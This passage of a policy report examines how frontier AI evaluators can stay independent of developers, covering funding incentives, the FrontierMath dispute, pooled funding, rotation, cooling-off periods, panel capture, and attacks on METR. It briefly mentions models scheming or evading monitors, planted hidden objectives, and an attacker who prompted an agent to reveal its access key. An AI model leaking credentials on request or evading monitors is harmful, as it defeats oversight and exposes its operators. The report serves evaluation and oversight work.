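Penalties can also arrive too late to matter much to the people writing the reports. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts that S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over the inflated ratings they gave mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. S&P agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $860 million in 2017, roughly a decade after the ratings. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to complex securities, so that issuers could no longer choose their own. The final law only ordered a study of the idea, and regulators never adopted it.

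### What an honest report can cost

Suppose an AI auditor finds a serious flaw at a developer that pays it $1 million a year and would otherwise stay for five more years. If an honest adverse report has a 50% chance of losing the client, its expected cost to the auditor is 0.5 × $5 million, or $2.5 million. If a false clean report has a 10% chance of being detected and the penalty is $5 million, its expected cost is $0.5 million, so the auditor can expect to save $2 million by lying.

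The two costs match only if the chance of detection is 50%, since 0.5 × $5 million is $2.5 million. If someone re-checked 20% of the reports, as in Gujarat, and caught every false one among them, the expected penalty would still be only $1 million. The penalty could be raised instead, but with a 10% chance of detection it would have to be $25 million, which could bankrupt a small evaluator.

If an outside body assigns the auditor and guarantees its fee, an adverse report no longer puts the client's $5 million at risk.

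| Arrangement | Expected cost of an honest adverse report | Expected cost of a false clean report | Detection needed to balance them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | 50% |
| A central pool pays, but the developer still chooses | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | 50% |
| A central body assigns and pays | None | $0.5 million | Honesty costs less at any chance above zero |

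Re-checks are still necessary when auditors are assigned. At a 10% chance of detection, an auditor who skips careful testing risks an expected loss of $0.5 million. If careful testing costs $600,000 more than a superficial check, the chance of detection has to exceed 12% to make skipping it unprofitable. The developer could also secretly pay the auditor for a false report, which would be profitable for the auditor at any amount above $0.5 million if the chance of detection is 10%, or above $2 million if it is 40%.

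Most evaluators care about more than money, and few would certify something they knew to be false. But the same incentives apply to smaller decisions, such as whether to call a flaw "serious" or "notable".

### Who pays AI evaluators now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) provides the broadest evidence on AI evaluators' funding. It traced every evaluation in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, to the organisation that carried it out and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations internally, and outside organisations ran the other 165 or so. The same outside organisations appeared across several developers' cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders recurred more often than chance would explain.

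The mapping can include only funding that organisations disclose and evaluations that developers choose to mention in a system card, so an outside test that a developer left out would not appear. The figures also count a short automated test and a month of expert work as one evaluation each, so they do not show how much scrutiny outsiders provided.

OpenAI offers to compensate all of its outside assessors with direct payment, free or subsidised use of its models, or both, though some decline. The company says that no payment depends on the results, which rules out the most direct kind of influence. But this promise does not cover future work, and in the worked example the auditor was under pressure because it risked losing the next five years of work, not its fee for the current report.

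New laws may leave the choice of evaluator with the developer. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with the law. The developer still hires the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's original system.

### The FrontierMath benchmark

A developer's money can damage trust in a test even if it changes no result, as a dispute over a mathematics benchmark shows. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a benchmark of new, unpublished problems. That December, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

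Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a 50-problem set that Epoch AI was still completing. Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the benchmark's launch in November but did not get permission until shortly before the o3 announcement. A contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, that mathematicians had contributed problems without knowing who was paying. Epoch AI apologised and acknowledged that its contract had never prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

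OpenAI said it had not used the problems to guide o3's development, and no public evidence contradicts this. Epoch AI also kept the right to test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The earlier score may still have been right, because the released model was a different version, and the problems and computing power may have differed too. But the result shows why independent retests are useful when the company reporting a score also owns the test.

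Epoch AI has since promised to disclose sponsors and their access to data from the start. Its *Funders* page lists later paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch AI says there that it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before taking on a project. It also reports investing some of its money in semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio. A financial auditor could not hold shares in a client, and an AI evaluator could easily exclude the companies it tests from its portfolio.

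### Donations and free computing

METR relies on donations instead of fees from developers. Its *Updates* page reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so an evaluator can raise substantial funding without charging the companies it examines. Its listed supporters include several foundations, Britain's AI Security Institute, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, which gathers large donations for nonprofits.

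METR did not always refuse gifts from developers' employees. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to them as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. Barnes also named free access to models as a source of conflicting incentives. This access can be worth a lot of money. METR (2026) disclosed that a thief had used a stolen access key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free. A donor could pay for computing in the developer's place, but could not replace the access that METR, or Transluce in its unpaid pilot at OpenAI, might lose after a harsh report.

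Donors can also influence evaluators. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has given Epoch AI about $48 million since 2022, more than 95% of the donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount. Coefficient Giving's main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Losing this one donor could hurt Epoch AI far more than losing any single client, though none of this shows that anyone has interfered with its work. Donors may also push evaluators in the opposite direction from developers, because a foundation alarmed about AI may prefer to fund groups that find alarming things.

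More money with links to developers may be coming. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a commentator's newsletter article, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth, and projects this could amount to $37.8 billion. The pledge names no recipients. METR's policy would rule out a direct gift from the founders while they work at Anthropic. It is less clear how the policy would treat their money if they gave it to an independent foundation that then chose to support METR.

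### Pooled funding and random assignment

The most direct way to apply the lessons of Gujarat would be a common fund that both chooses and pays evaluators. In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press that leading developers contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated at $10 million to $50 million for each top company. Even the lower figure equals the annual budget of the US government's testing centre.

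An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, set minimum qualifications for assessors and approve testing methods. The proposal also calls for a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and for penalties on companies that retaliate. Koivula and Tlaie wanted the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to provide the initial money. That might get the fund started quickly, but it would give the companies under evaluation influence over the fund's original design.

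*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for government-funded institutes that the law insulates from developers. Funding them through taxes or a compulsory levy would prevent a company from withdrawing its contribution after a bad report, though ministers could still cut the budget. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* favours a market with accreditation and a broker to match evaluators with developers. A broker could help small evaluators find work, but if the developer makes the final choice, an evaluator still risks losing a client over a bad report.

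Koivula and Tlaie's fund would select assessors, but not necessarily at random. In the worked example, the evaluator loses nothing by being honest once the developer no longer controls the choice, whether a manager or a lottery makes it. Random assignment also guards against favouritism by the fund and makes it harder for a developer to cultivate the evaluator it expects to get.

### Too few evaluators to draw from

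Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the experiment, and more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed. Frontier AI has far fewer evaluators. Brundage and colleagues describe a small number of specialised private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, which often focus on particular risks. Random assignment could therefore send a biosecurity group to test for scheming, and its report would be independent but of little value.

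A single assessment also involves different kinds of work. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* argues that producing evidence and judging a company's overall case for safety seem to require very different skills, and sees little benefit in having security testers work at the organisation that makes the overall assessment. A fund could therefore assign each part of the job separately. But if only three groups can do a particular part, and one has a conflict of interest, the lottery can only choose between two. If the developer can also reject one of those on security grounds, it has in effect chosen its evaluator. The fund would need to limit such rejections and publish how often each developer makes them.

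For specialised work, the fund would do better to choose evaluators on merit and publish its reasons, at least until there are more evaluators. It could randomly assign automated tests that several groups can run equally well. Assignments would also have to last longer than a visit to a textile plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must first learn a client's books, and a developer's training systems are at least as complicated as those books.

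A fund could also increase the supply of evaluators by paying for more than individual reports. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws on African AI organisations to argue that short projects can produce good evaluations but do not sustain the staff and expertise needed to follow a model through its updates. It recommends multi-year funding. Evaluators also compete with developers for researchers, and would probably lose them if the fund paid only the lowest acceptable price. In Gujarat, low audit prices were a sign that auditors were not doing the work.

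Re-checks are harder in AI than in a factory. A second team can repeat an automated test on the same saved version of a model, allowing for some variation in its answers, but it cannot easily repeat a month of interviews and judgement. There is also not always a correct result to measure accuracy against. To create one, a fund could give evaluators models in which researchers had planted a hidden objective, and pay a bonus to those who found it. This would test skill and effort, though it would reveal less about an evaluator's willingness to criticise a powerful company.

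### Who would control the fund?

A central fund would replace several clients with one. An evaluator that relied on the fund for all its work could lose all of it by offending the fund's managers, so in that respect it would be more vulnerable than a firm paid by six developers. The managers might stop giving difficult evaluators assignments after a large contributor complained, without ever asking for a gentler report.

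Voluntary contributions would make this more likely. If one developer supplied 40% of the budget and threatened to leave, the managers would have to consider the fund's survival as well as the quality of its evaluations. A legal duty to contribute under a fixed formula would remove most of that threat. The companies could still seek influence through the board, so neither they nor the largest donors should control appointments to it. The fund could also publish every assignment, rejection and early termination, so outsiders could see whether evaluators lost work after critical reports.

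Government testers could not always serve as a neutral alternative. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, says that the American and British testing bodies and the EU AI Office need outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates. It made five grants in the first half of 2026 to strengthen evaluation capacity and the institutions that use it. The same donors could therefore fund both private evaluators and the experts governments rely on. Several funders with different interests would be safer than one, even if evaluators had to spend more time raising money.

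Pooled funding also does not guarantee evaluators access to a developer's models. A fund could assign an evaluator to OpenAI, and OpenAI could refuse access or offer only a released model. Gujarat's plants had to accept their assigned auditors because the regulator required it. An AI fund would need a similar law or, failing that, contracts in which developers agreed in advance to accept any evaluator it assigned.

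## Do rotation, cooling-off periods and panels protect judgement?

Even an evaluator whom the developer neither chose nor pays can lose independence over time, through friendships with the developer's engineers or the hope of a job there. Accounting regulators have three rules against this. Partner rotation replaces only the person in charge of an audit, firm rotation replaces the whole audit firm, and a cooling-off period makes staff wait before moving between the auditor and its client.

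The American limits date from 2003, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* limits certain partners to five or seven years on the same audit, depending on their role. A question-and-answer text reproduced by PwC (2003) lists how long each must then stay away. The European limits come from a 2014 regulation and directive and apply to listed companies, banks and insurers.

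| Rule | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Partner rotation | Lead and reviewing partners: five years on, five off. Other audit partners: seven on, two off | Key partners: seven years on, three off |
| Firm rotation | None | Ten years on, four off. Member states may allow 20 years after a public tender, or 24 with joint auditors |
| Cooling-off | One year before a member of the audit team takes a job overseeing the client's financial reporting | Two years before a key partner takes a senior management post at the client |

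Under the American cooling-off rule, an audit firm stops being independent if a member of its audit team goes to work for the client too soon, according to the SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*. The rule does not forbid anyone to take a job, but a company that wants to keep its auditor has to wait before hiring from the audit team.

### Changing the person in charge

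Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied the corrections that auditors in China required before companies published their accounts. Corrections were more frequent in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. A successor may notice problems that the departing partner had stopped seeing, and a partner who knows that a colleague will soon read the files has a reason to fix problems first.

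American evidence for partner rotation is weaker. *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (2017), by Henry Laurion, Alastair Lawrence and James Ryans, found that companies discovered and announced more past errors after a new partner arrived, but did not make fewer new ones. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), by Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz, used better data, from the American audit regulator. On average, it found no decline in audit quality during a partner's term and little benefit from the new partner's fresh look.

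That result is reassuring about five-year terms, but it cannot show what would happen to a partner who stayed for 15 years. Audit firms also seemed to work to make the handover smooth. Partner rotation looks like a precaution that has a modest benefit and causes little disruption, mainly because the rest of the team stays and remembers how the client works.

### Changing the whole firm

Firm rotation loses that memory. In *Auditor Tenure and Audit Reporting Failures*, Marshall Geiger and K. Raghunandan (2002) studied 117 companies that went bankrupt and found that auditors in the early years of the relationship were more likely to have given no warning. In *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) found that fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years, and no more likely after a long relationship. But most of these companies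 changed auditors by choice, and companies in trouble have more reason to do so, so inexperience may not be the whole explanation.

Italy provides a better test because it has required listed companies to change audit firms every nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran et al., 2015) found that new auditors worked about 17% more hours than normal in the first year, for fees about 16% lower. Even so, the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years than later.

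A second Italian study is more favourable to rotation. Auditors in Italy served three-year terms, renewable twice. Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta (2016) found in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* that auditors were most cautious about clients' figures in the last term, when they had no renewal to lose. If that is why they were more cautious, much of the benefit comes from removing the prospect of more work, and a single long, non-renewable term would provide it from the start. Transluce has the opposite arrangement at OpenAI, a short pilot with a larger assessment to follow.

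The United States considered firm rotation twice. *A new spin for audit* (Treasury & Risk, 2011) reports that Congress settled for rotating partners and staff in 2002 after heavy lobbying by accountants. Congress also ordered a study from its auditing agency, the General Accounting Office. The agency reported in 2003 that first-year costs after a forced change could be 43% to 128% above the normal annual cost. About four in five of the large audit firms it surveyed thought a change raised the risk of a failed audit in the early years. Those firms had an obvious interest in the answer, but the bankruptcy and fraud studies also suggested a higher early risk.

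James Doty, then chair of the audit regulator, reopened the question of mandatory firm rotation in 2011 because inspectors were still finding auditors too eager to please. Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor who had compared partner rotation with firm rotation, told Treasury & Risk that switching to firm rotation would gain little. The House voted 321 to 62 in 2013 to forbid a firm rotation rule. The Senate never took up the bill, but the regulator dropped the idea in 2014.

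Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI and Apollo Research's four months are far shorter than the time limits for audit partners or resident nuclear inspectors, and at that length inexperience is a larger danger than familiarity. But the close relationships that time limits are meant to prevent can outlast a contract. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI to stress-test the training meant to prevent scheming, and its pilot now covers OpenAI's training. Apollo knows more about the subject than almost any newcomer would, but a finding that the training had failed might also reflect badly on its earlier advice. A colleague who had no part in the joint research could review that section of the report, and Apollo would not have to leave.

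### The hope of a later job

The evidence is mixed on whether officials who want a job in industry go easy on it. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounts. Those who later joined law firms that defend companies against the SEC had generally been tougher, perhaps because fighting a case hard shows employers their skill. There was some evidence, though, that those based in Washington had been softer.

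Both effects appear among credit rating analysts. *The Job Rating Game* (Elisabeth Kempf, 2020) found that Moody's analysts who later went to investment banks had rated securities more accurately than their colleagues, except for securities their future employer underwrote. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, 2016) compared departing analysts' ratings with another agency's ratings of the same companies. The analysts had inflated the ratings of the companies they were about to join, but not of the others they covered.

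An evaluator can become lenient before any firm offers them a job. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that much of this leniency extended to other firms where they might have found work. A cooling-off period doesn't restrain an examiner who favours several possible employers at once and may never move to any of them.

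Frontier AI combines the two situations. Developers want to hire people who are good at finding flaws, so an ambitious evaluator has a reason to be thorough. But the likely employers are also the companies under evaluation, and the analysts were lenient in that situation. There are so few developers that an evaluator who upsets two of them has lost a good part of the job market.

American banking law deals with a close equivalent, examiners who take jobs at banks they examined. In 2002 the chief federal examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington took a job at Riggs. Senate investigators reported in 2004 that the examiner had advised against formal action over the bank's weak controls on money laundering. Riggs had held millions of dollars for Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator. Congress then made senior examiners wait a year after leaving government before working for a bank if they had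 been its senior examiner for at least two of their last 12 months in government. The ban is narrow, since examiners may still join any bank whose examination they did not lead, and a version for AI evaluators could be equally narrow.

### Traffic between evaluators and developers

After METR published its Hugging Face report, one of its researchers left for OpenAI to model recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The researcher was known for METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete. The day before starting, the researcher wrote that OpenAI lacked the strategic awareness and thoughtfulness needed to build superintelligence responsibly, and planned to quit or change teams if the new team could not publish anything meaningful within four to six months.

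That does not look like an attempt to curry favour, and nothing public suggests that the prospect of the job affected METR's work. It is weaker evidence about colleagues who stay and may apply later. Some readers of the announcement raised the wider concern that if METR is a good route to a job at a developer, its staff have an incentive to write reports that developers like. The researcher also accepted the job without seeing OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy, which was available only to employees. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the policy keeps recruits out of dealings with a former employer.

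People also move from developers to evaluators. Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Brundage before founding AVERI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions recent recruits with other backgrounds, including researchers from top PhD programmes, former contractors and the founder of a nonprofit. Someone who has worked inside a developer knows which records exist and which official procedures people ignore, but may also hold shares in the company or end up judging their own old work. SEC rules let a client's former employee join the audit firm, but bar that person from any audit covering the time they worked for the client. An AI evaluator could adopt the same rule with little disadvantage.

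A strict ban on evaluators moving to developers would also keep useful people out of those companies. In July 2025 Korbak was at Britain's AI Security Institute and Balesni was at Apollo. Both then went to OpenAI and were involved in the Hugging Face investigation there. METR probably got better answers from people who had done its kind of work. OpenAI dismissed both in October, which suggests that former evaluators can quickly lose their jobs at a developer, whatever the reason.

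Rules about jobs do not cover friendships. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to withdraw from judging Anthropic under accountants' rules, by which an auditor who had lived with or dated a person under audit would have a conflict of interest. Disqualifying all of METR goes too far, because a conflict involving one person can often be solved by removing that person from the work. But METR would need to know about the relationships, and readers cannot learn from its disclosure whether anyone with such ties worked on a particular report.

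Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in that company's evaluation. Apollo's published details do not mention friendships or job applications. An evaluator could extend the rule to both. For jobs, it could apply from the first serious conversation, before a cooling-off period would begin.

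### Cooling-off in OpenAI's pilots

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods to apply in both directions. OpenAI lists "cool off periods" alongside conflict disclosures among the protocols for its embedded assessments. Transluce does not mention a cooling-off period in the summary of its terms.

How much a cooling-off term protects an assessor's judgement depends on whether it covers moves from OpenAI to the assessment teams, moves the other way, or both. If it only keeps recent OpenAI employees off the teams, it stops assessors from judging former colleagues or their own work, but it also excludes some of the people who know where to look for problems. The prospect of a job offer from OpenAI during the pilot or soon after it is a bigger threat to assessors' judgement, so OpenAI would have to agree not to recruit them for a time. A year would match the American rules for auditors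 and bank examiners.

A contract may be a poor way to impose a cooling-off period. California voids most agreements that stop people from taking a job, and agreements between organisations not to hire each other's staff can breach competition law. The SEC's method avoids California's restriction by disqualifying the audit firm instead of barring the employee from the job, but it could backfire in AI. If hiring one METR researcher disqualified METR from assessing OpenAI for a year, OpenAI could get rid of a critical evaluator by making one of its researchers a generous offer.

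Credit rating law offers a better model. When an American rating agency's employee joins a company they helped to rate within the previous year, the agency must review whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating and correct it if so. An AI evaluation organisation could likewise have someone else re-check a departing employee's recent work on their new employer, and publish the result. The developer could keep the recruit out of all dealings with that organisation for a year. Evaluators could still accept jobs with developers, and a developer that hired a critic would gain only the critic's skill.

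### How much a panel helps

Rotation and cooling-off periods are meant to keep each evaluator honest, while a panel is meant to work even if some of its members fail. Suppose five evaluators study the same question, and each has a 20% chance of being captured. If one of them worked alone, a serious finding would go unreported 20% of the time.

To control a five-member panel that decides by majority vote, someone must capture at least three members. If each member independently has a 20% chance of being captured, the chance of this is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or about 5.8%. If any member may publish a dissent, all five must be captured to suppress the finding, and the chance falls to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Both figures return to 20% if the members share a funder or employer that sways them all together.

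Real panels would fall in between. For the middle row below, we assume that a shared influence determines the outcome for every member in one assessment out of ten, and that members are captured independently in the rest.

| How capture happens | One evaluator | Five, majority decides | Five, any member may dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| Through a shared influence in one case out of ten | 20% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
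| Always through a shared influence | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A small amount of shared influence barely changes the majority vote but makes silence more than 60 times as likely on a panel whose members may dissent. The right to dissent is still worth having, since 2% is much better than 7%, but its value depends on at least one member not needing what the others need. A panel of five nonprofits with the same main donor would have no such member, nor would a panel of five evaluators who all hope for another invitation from the same developer. Shared tools can have a similar effect. METR used an OpenAI model to read transcripts in the Hugging Face inquiry, and if every panel member relied on that model, they could all miss the same thing without anyone being captured.

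Allowing individual dissent also increases false alarms. If honest members wrongly object to a safe model 5% of the time and captured members never object, one evaluator would raise a false alarm in 4% of assessments. A panel whose members can each publish would produce at least one in about 18%. A majority would almost never raise a false alarm, but it would miss more real dangers. If honest members notice a real danger 80% of the time, a majority would report it in 75% of cases, while at least one member would report it in over 99%.

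Readers would therefore have to interpret a lone dissent with care. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous. On these figures, if one of five independent members objects, the chance that the model is dangerous is only about 3%, lower than before the review. If two object, it is about 60%. This assumes that all five saw the same evidence and were equally able to judge it. If the dissenter is the only biologist, or the other four share a donor, counting votes is misleading and the dissenter's reasons matter more.

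### What courts do

Courts have long used both parts of this design. Many American federal courts assign cases at random, for much the same reason that researchers assigned auditors at random in Gujarat, but random assignment fails when only one person is available. By 2021 one judge in Waco, Texas, was receiving nearly a quarter of the country's new patent cases, because companies that sued there knew which judge they would get. In 2022 the district's chief judge ordered that new Waco patent cases be assigned at random among 12 judges. A lottery among AI evaluators would have the same problem because there are too few specialists.

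American appeals judges usually sit in threes, and any of them may publish a dissent with reasons. The possibility of a dissent can influence colleagues even if nobody writes one. *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller, 1998) examined cases in which the law favoured one outcome and the majority's politics favoured another. Judges were more likely to follow the law if the panel included someone appointed by the other party, who could expose them for ignoring it. This is a reason to include on a panel of AI evaluators at least one member from outside the usual circle of safety groups, perhaps from a security firm or a university laboratory.

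Even judges with life tenure avoid dissenting. In *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner (2011) argued that a dissent takes work and irritates colleagues whom the judge will meet again. They found less dissent in appeals courts with fewer judges, where the same people sit together more often. AI evaluators have no life tenure and work in a smaller field than any of these courts, so a right to dissent would need some support, such as a guaranteed page in the published report and a rule that the panel's organiser cannot drop a member for dissenting.

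A developer could also use redaction to defeat the right to dissent. It can have a dissenter's evidence removed if the evidence is confidential, but a statement that one member rejects the panel's conclusion reveals no trade secret. The contract should bar the developer from having that statement redacted.

### Four evaluators with four questions

Each of the four organisations in OpenAI's pilots has its own brief, so they are not a panel judging the same question. If Apollo wrongly concluded that models had not tried to subvert their developers, the other three might have seen nothing that contradicted it.

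When evaluators answer separate questions, however, each added evaluator raises the chance that at least one is captured. If each of four evaluators has a 20% chance of capture, that chance is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. OpenAI is unlikely to capture the whole programme, but one of the four answers could well be unreliable, and nobody would be in a position to notice. Dividing the work covers more ground with the same number of people, so it is a reasonable choice for a first pilot, but the results should not be presented as four independent opinions on OpenAI's safety.

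The four briefs overlap in places. Apollo and METR will both look at training, and Apollo's conclusion will depend partly on tests, which Transluce will review. OpenAI could let the groups compare findings on these points, and each could then publish whether it agreed with the others. Even then, the four would not be independent of each other in the sense the calculation requires, because they all depend on OpenAI for access.

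### What a small field can manage

Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Apollo has six people at OpenAI. Placing five teams of six at each of five developers would require 150 people. Few organisations could supply one such team today, and Gyges considered METR too thinly staffed for Anthropic alone.

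Most of the benefit comes from the second team, however. If teams are captured independently of one another and any of them may publish, a second team reduces the chance of silence from 20% to 4%, and a third reduces it to 0.8%. So it would make sense to have two teams answer the one or two questions on which a release depends, such as whether the developer's monitors can catch a model that is trying to evade them, and to divide the other questions between them. The second team could be much smaller than the first if it started from the same records and tried to reach the conclusion independently.

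Compulsory firm rotation should wait, because with only three or four capable organisations it would regularly replace people who understand a developer's systems with people who do not. The Italian evidence suggests that auditors need about three years to recover from a rotation. Rotating team leaders is already practical. For example, a METR employee who has led the work at Anthropic for two years could swap places with whoever leads the work at another developer, while the rest of both teams stayed.

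Long bans on joining developers could worsen the shortage, because a young researcher may turn down a job at an evaluator if it rules out most of the better-paid jobs in the field. A one-year wait that covers only the developer they have just assessed would rule out far fewer. An evaluator can also remove staff with conflicts of interest and re-check the work of people who leave, without a waiting period or a developer's consent.

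## Do evaluators need protection from threats, surveillance and hacking?

Rules on conflicts of interest don't stop outsiders from stealing an evaluator's files or frightening its staff. One view is that evaluators will become targets as their findings affect larger sums of money and the interests of states. A report that delays a major model could cost its developer billions, and foreign intelligence services would like to know what the most advanced models can do. The opposing view is that there is little sign of such targeting so far, and that heavy security would do more harm than good by hiding who the evaluators are and what they found. The attacks METR disclosed in 2026 suggest that theft is already a problem, but they provide much less evidence about intimidation.

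### Two attacks on METR

At the end of August, METR explained how a thief spent about $600,000 worth of its free computing credits. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. The researcher had used AI to write the app, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching newly registered websites for AI-related words. The attacker prompted an agent on the server to reveal its access key, then used the key for three weeks.

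METR was slow to notice partly because the credits were free, so there was no growing bill to alarm anyone. METR also could not set a spending limit on the key, and its staff were accustomed to heavy usage and strange error messages from large evaluations. The researcher had no access to confidential models or information, and METR and its security consultant, Calif, found no sign that the attacker had reached anything beyond the key.

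The May attack was more worrying because the attackers targeted METR specifically, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. Someone tipped METR off about them. They tried to break into accounts, scanned new services and sent staff phishing messages, using AI agents for much of their search for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR had accidentally left open a route into a database of test records. The database was meant to cover only non-sensitive models, but it also contained some outputs from sensitive ones by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a bounty. The attackers had probed the same route in passing, but METR found no indication that they discovered the flaw or saw any non-public data.

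After the tip-off, METR shut down nearly all its public-facing services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. It has since separated its public systems from its internal ones, hired a security lead and added spending alerts where it could. Researchers now need a security review before they put an app online.

Neither attacker seems to have wanted to change a finding. But an attack that steals nothing can still damage an evaluation by forcing the evaluator to stop work. If METR had closed its systems for five days during the three weeks it had to test o3, it would have lost about a quarter of its time.

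### Security as protection and as an excuse

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A thief who broke into METR might therefore learn about four developers, all of which can spend far more on security than a nonprofit can. METR's most sensitive information includes how companies build and train their models, what has gone wrong internally and planned release dates, which alone could be valuable to a rival or a stock trader.

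METR keeps this material behind internal barriers, so most stolen accounts would reveal little of it. The barriers also reduce the number of colleagues who can check a sensitive finding.

Developers could use security requirements to keep evaluators out. Before sharing an internal model, a developer might require a guarded room, background checks and a year of audited security records. Each requirement may be reasonable for a model that a foreign state would like to steal, but together they could exclude every small evaluator without the developer having to admit that it feared the findings. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside assessor checks the design of an organisation's security controls as of a particular date. The more demanding Type II checks whether the controls worked over several months. If a developer began to insist on Type II just after a critical report,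 it could say it was following good practice.

To help judge whether such a demand is genuine, outsiders could check whether the developer also applies it to its own contractors with similar access. If it does not, security is probably not the whole reason. Developers could also publish their requirements in advance, so that people would notice if they raised them for one inconvenient evaluator.

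Working inside the developer's offices avoids much of the problem, since the secrets never leave the building, but it makes surveillance easier. OpenAI supplies devices for Transluce's pilot, and a company can usually read what is on its own laptops. An evaluator who types an engineer's name into interview notes may expose that engineer as a source. The contract could forbid the company to open evaluators' files unless it suspects a security breach, and require it to tell the evaluators whenever it opens them.

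### Threats against judges

Federal judges in the United States also make findings that angry or powerful people dislike, and officials have counted the threats against them for years. On 19 July 2020, a gunman posing as a delivery driver went to Judge Esther Salas's home in New Jersey, killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and critically wounded her husband, Mark Anderl. The gunman, a lawyer who had brought a case before Salas, also planned to attack other judges. He got her address from online directories (Ciolli 2026, *Judicial Security in the Data Economy*).

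The U.S. Marshals Service protects federal judges, and its latest official figures, in *Protective Investigations*, run to 15 June 2026. Its fiscal year starts in October.

| Fiscal year | Judges threatened | Threats to judges | Investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 302 | 403 | 1,362 |
| 2023 | 455 | 630 | 1,060 |
| 2024 | 379 | 509 | 822 |
| 2025 | 396 | 564 | 807 |
| 2026, to 15 June | 266 | 347 | 477 |

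Roughly 15% of the 2,600 or so active judges received at least one recorded threat in 2025. If threats continued at the pace of the first eight and a half months of 2026, the year would end with about 490, fewer than in 2025 and well below the 2023 peak. Another official measure, "security incidents of significant concern", increased by 57% in the year to September 2025 and was on course to rise again, according to Thanawala (2026), in *US judges reveal panic buttons, private security in chilling new reports*. The two measures count different things, so serious incidents may have become more common even as the total number of threats fell.

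Threats can affect judgement even when nobody carries them out. Two studies published in September drew on interviews with dozens of judges. One, speaking anonymously, admitted considering a different ruling to avoid abuse that could endanger the judge's family. Federal judges cannot easily lose their jobs or pay, but that does not protect them or their families from threats. Because this was a single judge who only considered a different ruling, the admission does not show how often threats work.

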